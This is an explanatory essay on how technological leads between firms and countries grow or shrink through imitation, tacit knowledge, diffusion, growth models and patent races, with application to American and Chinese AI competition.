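# Do technological leads grow or shrink? Imitation, knowledge spillovers and catch-up

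## What a technological lead is and how it is measured

A technological lead is the advantage that one firm, laboratory or country holds over others in what it can make or do. The frontier is the best technology in use anywhere at a given time. The leader works at the frontier, and followers work behind it. Economists, historians and, more recently, people who study artificial intelligence have asked what decides whether a leader pulls away or is caught. A leader usually earns more and knows more than its rivals, and it can use the money and knowledge for further research. Meanwhile, its rivals read its papers, buy its products, hire its engineers and sometimes steal from it.

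### Why knowledge leaks and why copying still costs

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, as with a lathe, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, treated technology as nonrival and only partly excludable. His example is the design for a new product. Any number of factories can use the same design at once, and copying it with a photocopier or disk drive costs very little compared with creating it. Law and encryption keep some users out, but knowledge that still spreads produces a knowledge spillover, a benefit that others get from research they did not pay for.

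Nonrivalry, which makes designs cheap to copy, also helps the leader, at least if the leader is large. Romer imagines a maker of disk drives that doubles its factories and workers and so doubles the storage it produces. If it also doubles the engineering hours spent on the design, and gets a drive of 30 megabytes instead of 20, the storage it produces triples. A firm with a big market can spread the cost of a design over more units than a small firm can.

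Romer acknowledges that free copying is an idealisation. He contrasts a design with a person's ability to add, since training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. Much technology is more like the ability to add than like a design, because it depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and that documents do not fully convey.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how laboratories copied the TEA laser, a new kind of high-pressure gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had built in 1968 and announced in 1970. The equipment was cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet Collins found nobody who had built one from written sources alone, though several had tried. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article contains "always enough to show that you've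 done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. The British laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had hired someone who had worked in one. One group built what seemed to them an exact copy, but could not make it work and gave up.

In a second, much longer case, physicists in Moscow measured how long a sapphire crystal rings after being set vibrating, and reported values that no Western laboratory could reproduce for about 20 years. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes how a Glasgow group reproduced them in 1999, after a week in Moscow and two visits from a Russian colleague. On such visits, scientists pass on trade secrets, details that the expert thinks too obvious to mention and the newcomer does not know to ask about, and habits that neither realises are important. The 20 years overstate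 the difficulty, since Western groups were not trying throughout, and Collins attributes only part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. Western physicists also doubted the Russian results, or suspected that Moscow had special crystals.

Tacit knowledge tends to become less tacit as researchers learn which details matter and write them down, or as somebody packages the procedure as equipment that works when switched on. But some knowledge still goes unrecorded. The New York Times (2026) reported that Renee Wegrzyn, a co-founder of the company Transfyr, recorded only a fraction of her work on proteins in her laboratory notebook and had to leave even more out of her published results.

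A follower gains little from access to the leader's knowledge if it cannot understand it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) use the term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. Their evidence includes studies in which firms that did their own research made better use of other people's, and an experiment in which students learned the programming language LISP more effectively if they had learned Pascal first. A follower's own research therefore produces discoveries and also helps it understand the leader's. A firm that stays out of a field in its early years may be unable to enter later, because it can no longer judge what is worth copying. Spillovers should therefore help a close follower much more than a distant one.

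### Four ways to state a lead

The level gap is the difference in capability or output between leader and follower at one moment, and the ratio is one of those two levels divided by the other. The time lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped advancing.

Suppose a leader stands at 200 and a follower at 100, and both have been doubling every 12 months. The ratio is 2 and the lag is 12 months. Two years later, they stand at 800 and 400, and both begin doubling every 6 months. Suppose also, for now, that the follower's pace does not depend on the leader.

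| Month | Leader | Follower | Level gap | Ratio | Time lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 24, before the speed-up | 800 | 400 | 400 | 2 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 24, after the speed-up | 800 | 400 | 400 | 2 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 30 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 | 2 | 6 months | 6 months |

By month 24 the level gap has quadrupled and the ratio is unchanged. The speed-up then halves the lead measured in months. Catch-up time falls at once because it depends on the follower's pace from now on, while the time lag takes half a year to fall because it still reflects the leader's earlier, slower progress. The lead shrinks even though neither party has affected the other, because a general acceleration shortens every lead measured in time. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo missed this point in a 2019 argument about AI and corrected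 it in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

The measure that matters depends on what the leader wants its lead for. A manufacturer competing on price cares about the ratio of its costs to its rival's. A government that wants to pause to check a dangerous technology needs to know the catch-up time.

Catch-up time and time lag differ even without an acceleration if the follower has been learning from the leader. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models an AI follower that is 6 months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted. Each month the follower closes about a tenth of the remaining level gap by learning from the leader (this share is the diffusion rate), and it adds some research of its own. Learning supplies 81% of its progress at the start, but as the gap narrows there is less left to learn, and the follower has to close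 the last part through its own, slower research. Gan took the 6 and 12 months from other forecasters' judgement, and the 81% follows from them and the model's other assumptions. None of these figures is an estimate for a real country.

In the same model, three of the measures change differently if both sides agree to pause for two years. The level gap stays the same. The time lag, taken literally, grows from 6 months to 30, because it counts the time since the leader passed the follower's current level. But computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that then broke the agreement would reach the leader's level in 5.7 months instead of 12. Anyone judging the leader's safety by the time lag would therefore think it had improved, even though the leader would have about half as long to respond.

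### Scores, months and output

Press coverage of American and Chinese AI in 2026 has the same difficulty. In April The Next Web (2026) gave the performance gap between the two countries' best models as 2.7%, a figure from Stanford University's AI Index. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in a state newspaper, put it at around 3% and called that the lowest on record. Yet in April the China analyst Kyle Chan wrote in testimony to a committee of the US Congress that Chinese models trailed by "several months or more". By late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* was reporting scores of 65 and 47 for the leading American and Chinese models on one widely used index, a shortfall of 28%. It also cited an estimate that the gap between a slightly older pair of models was six to seven months.

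Some of the difference between 3% and 28% may be real change between spring and autumn, and the index had also recently changed its methods. But a percentage gap between test scores depends heavily on where the scale has its zero. In some rating systems, such as the one used in chess, only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Two models rated 1,500 and 1,460 on such a scale are 2.7% apart. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would put them 8% apart without changing how often one beats the other. A lag in months avoids this problem, although it still varies with the choice of test.

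Economists cannot test a whole economy's technology directly, so they infer it from output. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Its growth is the growth of output minus the growth of each input, weighted by that input's share of income. If output grows by 5%, capital by 6% with a share of one third, and labour by 1.5% with a share of two thirds, the inputs account for 3 percentage points of output growth and TFP for the remaining 2. Romer (1994), in *The Origins of Endogenous Growth*, calls this quantity a residual and notes that it grows at different rates in different countries.

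A residual includes whatever the economist failed to measure. In the 1950s, as Romer recounts in his earlier paper, economists attributed almost all the growth in American output per hour to technological change; later economists attributed more of it to labour and capital. A country can also have low TFP because its factories are badly run or half idle, even if its engineers know everything the leader's engineers know. So a gap in TFP is only rough evidence of a gap in knowledge.

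### Forces that lengthen or shorten a lead

Four forces tend to lengthen a lead:

- Profits from the current product pay for research on the next one.
- Producers learn by doing, and a leader that makes more learns more, provided that the lessons stay inside the firm.
- A leader may own better tools for research itself, as when an AI developer uses its newest model to help build the one after.
- Talent and investors go to whoever has a reputation for being ahead, though Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, reported that the flow of technical experts to the United States was slowing to a trickle while the country still led.

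Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* adds that a product with more users yields more data and that big companies lobby for regulations that keep newcomers out.

Six forces tend to shorten it:

- Publication gives rivals the method or, failing that, the news that the thing is possible, which one physicist told Collins was half the battle with an early type of laser.
- Every sale of a product puts a working example into somebody else's hands.
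- Reverse engineering turns that example back into some of the knowledge that went into it.
- Staff who move take their tacit knowledge along, and because a person can work in only one place, the leader loses some of what the rival gains.
- Theft gets hold of documents, code or samples that the leader meant to keep, though not necessarily the skill to use them.
- Independent rediscovery needs nothing from the leader at all: by Collins's account a British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced TEA laser, a device that the Canadians kept secret for two years.

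Secrecy limits the first five of these with varying success, but it can't prevent the sixth, followers' own research. Even a leader that leaks nothing therefore has to make faster progress than its followers to keep its lead.

The balance between these forces is an empirical question, and there are several kinds of evidence on it. Growth models show what follows from assumed rates of research and learning and from equations whose form is also assumed. In Gan's equation, a follower learns faster the further behind it is, and cutting its own research does not change the diffusion rate. If Cohen and Levinthal are right, both assumptions fail for a follower that is far enough behind. Models of races also include the competitors' motives, and can show when a follower would rather give up than try to catch up.

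Studies of firms measure the delay between an innovation and its imitation, one product at a time. National histories cover leads that lasted for decades, while much besides technology was also changing. Isolated countries and groups are the closest thing to an experiment in going without spillovers, although they have often also been poor or had small populations. Histories of theft show how much time stolen knowledge saved, but only in the cases that became known. Statistical studies can estimate the average value of spillovers across many firms, if they can separate learning from everything else that makes neighbours prosper together. Measurements of AI systems are the most recent evidence and the most sensitive to the choice of test. Projections for advanced AI have to use numbers from all of these sources and apply them to conditions that nobody has yet observed.

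## Growth models of a leader and a follower

### Learning faster from further behind

The usual equation for how a follower learns comes from a theory of education. Better-educated American farmers took up new techniques earlier than less educated ones. In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) argued that the better-educated farmers could judge a new product from the technical literature, while the others sensibly waited until a friend had succeeded with it. They granted that some farmers might be both progressive and educated simply because they came from prosperous families.

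Nelson and Phelps distinguished the theoretical level of technology, which production would reach if every new technique spread at once, from the level in use. The theoretical level grows by a constant percentage each year, for reasons outside the model. They first assumed that the level in use trails the theoretical level by a fixed number of years, but found this unreasonable because people should adopt techniques faster when they have more to gain. They then assumed that the level in use rises each year by a share of the gap between the two levels, and that education increases this share.

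A wide gap then produces fast improvement, which narrows the gap and slows the improvement, until practice grows at the same rate as theory. From then on, the gap as a percentage of the level in practice equals theory's growth rate divided by the share of the gap closed each year. If theory grows by 2% a year and practice closes 10% of the gap each year, theory stays 20% ahead. Raising the share to 20% halves the gap to 10% but leaves long-run growth at 2%.

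The leader in this model is a stock of knowledge that anyone may learn from for free. If the leader is instead a country or firm, the model doesn't explain why anyone would pay for research rather than wait to copy. Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1995), in *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth*, assume that copying is costly. In their model the leading economies invent, and followers copy because copying is cheaper than inventing over some range. Followers slow down because copying costs tend to rise. They add that where property rights in ideas are poorly defined, leaders invent too little and followers copy too much.

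Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, work through a simplified version in which the leader invents new types of machine or part, and the cost of copying one rises with the fraction of the leader's range that the follower already has. Suppose the cost is proportional to this fraction, and a follower with half the leader's range expands its own by 3% a year. At three quarters of the leader's range, copying costs 50% more, so the follower expands by only 2%. If the leader is also expanding by 2%, the follower stays at three quarters. As in Nelson and Phelps's model, though through a different mechanism, the follower ends up growing as fast as the leader but remains some distance behind it.

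### The gap equation

Nelson and Phelps leave out the follower's own research. Gan includes it. Let the leader advance by v units of capability a year and the follower's own research add a units. Let G be the level gap and d the diffusion rate per year. Then

change in G per year = v − a − d × G

The leader widens the gap by v. The follower narrows it by a through its own work and by d × G through learning. The gap stops changing when these balance, which happens at

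G = (v − a)/d

If v = 10, a = 4 and d = 0.3, the gap settles at 6/0.3 = 20 units, where the follower gains 6 units a year from learning and 4 from its own research, matching the leader's 10. At a gap of 50, learning would bring 15 units a year and the gap would shrink by 9 a year. The gap would grow by 4.5 a year if it were only 5 units, because learning would then bring just 1.5. In both cases, the gap's distance from 20 halves about every 2.3 years.

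A leader moving at 10 units a year was at the follower's present level 2 years ago. In general the settled time lag is the gap divided by v, or

time lag = (1 − a/v)/d

The lag cannot settle above 1/d, which is 3.3 years here, because a/v cannot be negative. This maximum is the average time a piece of the leader's knowledge takes to reach a follower that discovers nothing itself.

The ceiling limits how much a leader can lengthen the lag by speeding up. If the leader doubles its pace to 20 units a year, the gap grows from 20 units to 53, but the lag grows only from 2 years to 2.7. Even at 100 units a year, the lag would be 3.2 years. Halving the diffusion rate at the original pace would lengthen the lag to 4 years, so a leader that wants a longer lead in time would gain more from this than from any increase in speed, provided that the diffusion rate does not depend on the leader's speed.

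A leader that slows down loses much of its lead but may still stay ahead. If it drops from 10 units a year to 5, the gap shrinks from 20 towards 3.3 but never reaches zero, because the leader still outpaces the follower's own research. If it drops to 3, the follower passes it after about six and a half years. In Gan's model, the leader keeps its lead indefinitely only if its speed, v, is at least as large as a, the speed of the follower's own research. Once the follower is in front, it has nothing left to learn from its rival and advances only through its own research.

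The same equation describes economies that grow by percentages, if levels are measured in hundredths of a natural-log unit. Then v = 10 means the leader grows by about 10% a year, and a gap of 20 means its level is 22% above the follower's. The lag is still 2 years.

### Catching a leader that has stopped

Now let the leader halt, so that v = 0. The gap shrinks by a + d × G a year. The quantity G + a/d therefore shrinks at the constant proportional rate d, and the gap closes when this quantity has fallen from its starting value to a/d. The time this takes is

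catch-up time = ln(1 + d × G/a)/d

where ln is the natural logarithm and G is the gap at the moment of the halt. In the example, d × G/a is 6/4 = 1.5, the logarithm of 2.5 is 0.92, and dividing by 0.3 gives 3.1 years.

The follower was 2 years behind when the leader halted, but it takes about 3 years to catch up. At the moment of the halt it is moving at 10 units a year, fast enough to cover the 20-unit gap in 2 years. But 6 of those 10 units come from learning, which slows as the gap closes. After a year the gap is about 11 units and the follower's speed has fallen to 7.4 units a year. After two years the gap is 5 units and the speed is 5.5. The follower covers the last stretch at little more than its own 4 units a year.

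The more a follower depends on learning, the more its catch-up time exceeds its lag. A follower whose own research adds only 1 unit a year would settle 3 years behind the same leader, but would need 7.7 years to catch up if the leader halted. A follower with no research of its own would approach the leader's level without ever reaching it. A follower whose own research speeds up during the halt will catch up sooner than the formula predicts.

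### When distance makes learning harder

In all these equations, a follower that falls further behind learns more. Cohen and Levinthal's work on absorptive capacity suggests that a follower far enough behind may understand too little to learn. Benhabib and Spiegel compare Nelson and Phelps's rule with a logistic rule, under which followers learn slowly when they are very close to the leader, because little is left to learn, and also when they are very far behind.

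Suppose again that the leader grows by 10% a year and the follower would grow by 4% alone. With a diffusion rate of 0.3, the choice of rule makes little difference. The follower settles at 83% of the leader's level under Nelson and Phelps's rule and at 80% under the logistic one. With a rate of 0.05, it settles at 45% under Nelson and Phelps's rule but keeps falling further behind under the logistic rule, because logistic learning can add at most 5 percentage points to its growth, for a total of 9% a year.

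To find out which rule fits better, Benhabib and Spiegel used the growth of total factor productivity in 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and measured the ability to learn by years of schooling. Their estimates favoured the logistic rule. They calculated that a country's adults needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 for its productivity to keep pace with that of the United States. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the threshold, which had risen slightly.

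The figure of 22 out of 27 is less impressive than it looks, because Benhabib and Spiegel sorted the countries with a threshold derived from the same 35 years of data. They say it is not a formal test. The statistical evidence for their preferred logistic rule is also fairly weak, and the rule's advantage fell within the margin of error when they used average schooling over the period instead of schooling in 1960. Still, the possibility that the logistic rule is right matters for any argument that followers always catch up, because the two rules make almost the same predictions for close followers but opposite ones for distant followers.

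Countries can learn from one another without becoming equally productive. The working paper *Technological Diffusion, Conditional Convergence, and Economic Growth* reports strong evidence that technology spreads between countries, but also productivity differences that persist in the long run, which it attributes to geography and institutions.

### Knowledge that builds on itself

So far the leader's speed has been a given number. To see whether a lead can feed on itself, suppose that nothing leaks and that each economy's progress depends on its own research and what it already knows. In Romer's model of 1990, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the amount of research. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that industrial countries had not grown faster as their research effort expanded, and proposed a modified version. In the notation of a later review,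 Jones (1998), in *Growth*, the change comes down to one exponent, φ:

growth in knowledge per year = S × A^φ

Here A is the stock of knowledge and S is research effort, the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Earlier discoveries make later ones easier if φ is above zero and harder if it is below zero, as when researchers have already found the easy ideas. Romer's model is the case φ = 1.

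Suppose two economies start with A = 1. The leader puts in twice the follower's effort, so S is fixed at 0.02 for the leader and 0.01 for the follower.

| φ | Ratio of leader to follower after 45 years | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.31 | The ratio rises towards 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | The ratio rises towards 4 |
| 1 | 1.57 | The ratio grows by 1% a year without limit |
| 2 | 5.5 | The leader's level becomes infinite in year 50 |

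After 45 years the follower is 22.5 years behind in every row, because an economy with twice the effort passes through the same levels in half the time. The ratio of the leader's level to the follower's depends on the returns to research. When φ is below 1, percentage growth slows as knowledge accumulates, and the ratio approaches a limit of 2 raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). When φ equals 1, both economies grow at steady rates, but the leader's rate is higher, so the ratio keeps growing. When φ is above 1, growth speeds up as knowledge accumulates, and the leader reaches the period of fast growth first.

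A head start alone has a different effect from a permanent advantage in effort. Suppose both economies have S = 0.01 and the leader begins with twice the follower's knowledge. With φ = 0.5, the ratio of the leader's knowledge to the follower's falls from 2 to 1.6 in a century and keeps falling towards 1. With φ = 1 it stays at 2, and it grows only if φ is above 1.

Jones argues that φ was below 1 in the twentieth century. If it had been 1, a growing population of researchers would have made growth accelerate exponentially. With φ below 1 and research effort growing at a steady n% a year, knowledge grows at n/(1 − φ)% a year. For example, if effort grows at 1% and φ is 0.5, knowledge grows at 2%. A country that moves a larger share of its workers into research reaches a higher level but does not permanently raise its growth rate. If two countries learn nothing from each other, a leader with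 twice its follower's research effort therefore ends up at a fixed multiple of the follower's level.

Jones also reviews models in which the number of products grows with population, so that the research effort on each product stays the same. In these models, knowledge grows no faster in a larger country, but faster in one with a larger share of its workers in research. He shows that this result requires the number of products to rise exactly in proportion to population and φ to equal 1.

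### When output pays for research

A richer economy can afford more research, so S may rise with A. If the research budget grows in proportion to knowledge and doubling the budget doubles the results, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to A^φ × A, which raises the exponent by 1. An economy with φ = 0.5, where head starts would fade without this feedback, then has an effective exponent of 1.5, so its head starts grow. But researchers may duplicate one another's work or run short of equipment. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power devoted to research only doubles the pace at a given level of capability. With returns like that, the feedback adds only 0.5 to the exponent, which brings this economy to exactly 1, the boundary between fading and growing head starts.

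Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) uses this kind of feedback to explain why world output grew ever faster for most of the past 10,000 years. More ideas produced more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown fairly steadily at about 2% a year. Davidson suggests that AI systems could restore the loop by taking the place of the extra people, which he considers plausible but far from certain. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also feeds output back into chips and research, and includes costs that slow the build-up of chips and other capital. But it has a single planner for the whole economy, so it has no leader or follower.

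Economists call growth superexponential if its percentage rate itself rises. A simple case is an economy whose growth rate is proportional to its size, as happens when the effective exponent is 2. If it starts at Y0 and k is a constant, its size after t years is

Y0/(1 − k × Y0 × t)

With k = 0.01, an economy of size 2 starts out growing at 2% a year and an economy of size 1 at 1%. After 25 years the larger has reached 4 and the smaller 1.33, so the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 3. After 45 years their sizes are 20 and 1.82, and the ratio is 11. By then the larger economy is growing at 20% a year and the smaller at 1.8%. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses the same formula for countries that neither trade nor copy.

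The time lag stays at 50 years because the smaller economy follows the same curve as the larger one, 50 years later. Catch-up time is also 50 years at every date, because no knowledge leaks from the leader to the follower. In the earlier example, the lag shrank because both parties began doubling every 6 months on the same date. Here each economy accelerates only once it has grown large enough itself, so the leader's acceleration doesn't speed up the follower's growth.

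In year 50 the formula gives the larger economy an infinite size, which is a common objection to such models. Something, perhaps a shortage of materials or energy, would have to slow growth before then. How large the ratio could become depends on how long growth accelerates before that happens.

### Feedback against diffusion

If the smaller economy also learns on its own, each year it adds k times its size squared through its own growth and d times the level gap, G, by copying. Without copying, the leader's growth rate would exceed the follower's by k × G, because the leader is larger. Copying adds d × G divided by the follower's size to the follower's growth rate. The ratio of the leader's size to the follower's therefore grows only if the growth rate the follower could achieve alone exceeds the diffusion rate, d.

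With d = 0.05, copying initially adds 5 percentage points to the follower's growth, far more than the 1 point the leader gains from its size.

| Year | Leader | Follower without copying | Ratio | Follower with copying | Ratio | Time lag with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 50 years |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 3.08 | 1.3 | 7.5 years |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 | 14.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 years |
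| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 40.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 years |

The ratio falls until the follower reaches size 5, when it could grow by 5% a year on its own, and then starts to rise. In this model, the feedback grows stronger without limit while the diffusion rate stays fixed, so the leader eventually pulls away. The time lag shortens throughout, so an observer who tracked only the lag would not notice that the ratio had started to rise.

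Whether a lead compounds depends on the returns to research and the diffusion rate. If the effective exponent is 1 or less and both economies make the same effort, a head start alone never widens the ratio, and any learning narrows it. If the exponent is exactly 1 and the leader has a permanent advantage in effort, the ratio grows forever without learning but settles at a finite level with learning, at least under Nelson and Phelps's rule. If the exponent is above 1, the leader pulls away from the follower at any fixed diffusion rate, provided growth continues long enough.

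But the diffusion rate might rise too, because a technology that speeds up research could also help a follower understand and copy the leader's work. If the diffusion rate in the example were always half the leader's current growth rate, the ratio would stay at 2, even as the leader's growth accelerated. If it always matched the leader's growth rate, the ratio would fall towards 1. Forethought regards diffusion as the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow all the others, but is unsure how strong diffusion would be.

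### The diffusion rate is an assumption

None of these equations can show how fast followers learn, because d goes into them as an assumption. Nor does observing a stable lead settle the matter. A leader advancing at 10 units a year keeps a lag of 2 years over each of these followers:

| Own research, units a year | Diffusion rate per year | Settled time lag | Catch-up time after a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
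| 7 | 0.15 | 2 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 | 0.30 | 2 years | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 0.45 | 2 years | 5.1 years |

The followers look identical while the leader keeps moving, but if the leader stopped, one of them would need more than twice as long as another to catch up. To tell them apart, an observer would need to see the leader change speed or the leaks stop, or have a separate measure of the follower's own research. Gan works backwards from an assumed catch-up time of 12 months. Even then, in the simplest version of the model, learning supplies 58% of the follower's progress if the lag is 8 months and 94% if it is 4 months.

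Nelson and Phelps called their models partial and "excessively simple". One simplification is that nobody in them responds to what others do. In practice, a leader can spend money on secrecy, which lowers d, or on research, which raises v. A follower can shift its researchers from copying to invention, or stop trying. Such choices partly determine the numbers that these models hold fixed.

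## Models of firms and states racing for a technology

In a race model, each side sees or guesses how far the other has got and then chooses how hard to work, so its effort depends partly on the size of the lead. Most of these models come from economists studying firms competing for a patent.

### Outbidding an entrant, or investing less

Suppose a monopolist will earn $10 million from its present process over the coming years, and someone could patent a modest improvement. If the monopolist gets the patent, it will earn $12 million. If an entrant gets it, the two will compete, and the monopolist will earn $3 million and the entrant $4 million. The entrant would pay up to $4 million for the patent, but the monopolist would pay up to $9 million, the difference between $12 million and $3 million.

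Richard Gilbert and David Newbery used this reasoning in 1982 to argue that a monopolist may outbid an entrant and so keep its monopoly. Gilbert explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006) that the monopolist can afford to bid more because competition lowers the industry's total profit. In the example, two competing firms earn 7 million between them and a single firm earns 12 million, so the monopolist can outbid the entrant by up to 5 million.

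However, 7 million of the monopolist's 9 million is existing profit that it would lose to a successful entrant. If no entrant were going to succeed, the monopolist would gain only 2 million from inventing, because the new process would replace one that already earned 10 million. Economists call this the replacement effect. Jennifer Reinganum included it in a 1983 model of a race in which spending on research raises a firm's chance of discovery but never guarantees it.

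Let e be the chance that the entrant would make the discovery if the monopolist did not. Making the discovery is then worth 2 + 7e million to the monopolist and 4 million to the entrant. The table also covers what economists call a drastic invention, one so good that the old process can no longer compete. With such an invention, the winner earns 20 million and the loser earns nothing.

| Entrant's chance, e | Modest: monopolist gains | Modest: entrant gains | Drastic: monopolist gains | Drastic: entrant gains |
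|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 25% | 3.75 | 4 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 4 | 15 | 20 |
| 100% | 9 | 4 | 20 | 20 |

Gilbert and Newbery assumed that the firm that spends most is certain to win, so a monopolist that lets itself be outspent knows that the entrant will get the patent (the bottom row). If discovery is uncertain, e is below 100%, and the monopolist always gains less than the entrant from a drastic invention. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1984), Reinganum concluded that the incumbent invests less than its challenger and usually loses the patent to it.

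For a modest improvement, whether the monopolist has more to gain depends on how serious a threat the entrant is. In the example, it does once e exceeds about 29%. Gilbert says it is easy to construct cases where the incumbent invests at more than twice the entrant's rate even though discovery is uncertain, if the old technology is a close enough substitute for the new one.

A market leader can also keep its market without keeping its lead in research. Salant (1982) pointed out in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly"* that if firms can sell patents, an entrant that is better at research than the incumbent always wins the race. In the example, an entrant that won the patent could sell it to the monopolist for anything between 4 and 9 million, and both would be better off than if they competed.

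### When a small lead ends the race

In these bidding models no firm can be ahead before the discovery. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) lets firms accumulate experience, so a firm's chance of discovery rises with the time it has spent on research. Two firms compete, and one starts slightly earlier. Research loses money at first and becomes profitable later. The prize is big enough for one firm to profit, but not for two if both continue to the end, and a firm that stops can't return.

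The later firm then drops out immediately, however short the head start. If both continued, the earlier firm would be the first to gain enough experience to make staying worthwhile even against a rival that never quit. It would never leave after that, and the later firm would have to quit because it would still expect a loss. Both firms can foresee this, so the later firm has no reason to spend anything in the meantime. It gives up even if its chance of making the discovery first would have been almost as good as the earlier firm's.

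Economists call this preemption. Once the rival has gone, the leader no longer needs to hurry. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had been alone from the start. In their model, the winner depends on how far each side is from the finish, how much each values the prize, how heavily it discounts the future and how efficiently it makes progress. A follower that wants the prize more than the leader does may therefore drive the leader out.

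Preemption is less likely to work on a government than on a firm. In the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, the follower quits because the prize is too small for two firms to compete for it profitably. If two governments each value a technology enough to keep working on it whatever the other does, a small lead would not make the follower quit.

### How a laggard gets back in

Fudenberg and colleagues found two ways a follower can stay in the race. One arises when research proceeds in stages. If the patent requires a preliminary invention, whose date depends partly on luck, the less experienced firm may make that invention first and take the lead. The former leader may then quit. A follower therefore has a reason to continue as long as it has some chance of becoming the favourite.

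The other is a delay before each firm sees what its rival has done. Suppose the prize is worth 20, and in each period a firm can advance one step at a cost of 1 or two steps at a cost of 3. The leader has one step left and the follower has two. Each chooses how many steps to take without seeing the other's choice. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins, and if they tie, each has an even chance of winning.

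If the leader always took the cheap single step, the follower would pay 3 for an even chance of winning 20. If the leader always took two steps, the follower would quit, and the leader would be spending more than it needed to. Each firm therefore chooses at random. The leader takes the single step 30% of the time, which makes the follower's expected winnings from chasing equal to its cost of 3. The follower chases 20% of the time, which gives the leader an expected profit of 17 from either choice. The firms tie in 6% of races, and the follower wins half of those, or 3% of all races.

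A follower two or more steps behind quits at once, because it cannot catch up before the leader notices, even with its greatest effort. If the firms saw each other's progress twice as often, a follower would have to be within half a step to stay in the race. As the delay in seeing a rival's progress approaches zero, any lead ends the race. With a larger prize, a follower that is one step behind stays in the race longer, and leapfrogging becomes more likely.

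### Whether the leader or the laggard works harder

A race may also continue for years without either side quitting. The gap then tends to widen if the leader works harder than the laggard, a pattern economists call increasing dominance. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader works harder, and both sides increase their efforts as the gap narrows.

Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, found more generally that the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the two firms' combined payoffs. Suppose a step by the leader raises its own profit by 3 and lowers the follower's by 1, while a step by the follower raises its own profit by 1 and lowers the leader's by 3. The leader gains more from a step, so it works harder and the gap tends to widen. Each step by the leader also raises combined profit by 2. If the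 numbers were swapped, the follower would work harder and combined profit would rise as the gap closed.

Combined profit usually rises with the gap if close rivals drive each other's prices down, as in the patent example. It may fall with the gap if the two products appeal to different customers, because two good products can then earn more than one good and one bad. If close rivals spend the most on research, as Harris and Vickers found, that spending is another reason for combined payoffs to be higher when the firms are far apart.

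Learning by doing can widen or narrow a lead. The firm that has sold more can produce more cheaply and undercut its rival, but a laggard may accept a loss on the next sale to learn from making the product. Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, modelled two firms that compete for one buyer after another. If firms care very little about future profits, or almost as much about them as about present ones, the leader is more likely to win the next sale, and its chances rise as its lead grows. Between these extremes, they constructed examples in which the leader has no such advantage. This may happen when the leader has little left to learn and the laggard still has a lot.

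A leader may also cut its spending and rely on what it already knows, which gives the follower a chance to catch up by spending more. Gilbert describes simulations of this by Ulrich Doraszelski, in which a firm's chance of discovery depends on both its accumulated knowledge and its current spending. If each addition to knowledge raises the chance of discovery by less than the last, the follower always outspends the leader. If each addition raises it by more, the follower outspends the leader only after building up enough knowledge of its own.

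Most of these models exclude copying, even though the chance to copy gives a laggard another reason to stay in the race. Jovanovic and MacDonald studied firms that can lower their costs by inventing or imitating, and found that a firm tends to rely mainly on one or the other. In their model, technological inequality between firms triggers imitation, so a laggard that is unlikely to take the lead by inventing may still find plenty to copy.

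### Innovation one step at a time

In *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, Philippe Aghion, Christopher Harris, Peter Howitt and John Vickers (2001) modelled a whole economy in which firms both copy and race. Each industry has two firms, and a laggard must draw level before it can take the lead. Level firms compete fiercely and earn little, so they innovate to escape the competition. A laggard several steps behind needs several discoveries before it earns much, so it puts less effort into innovating than level firms do.

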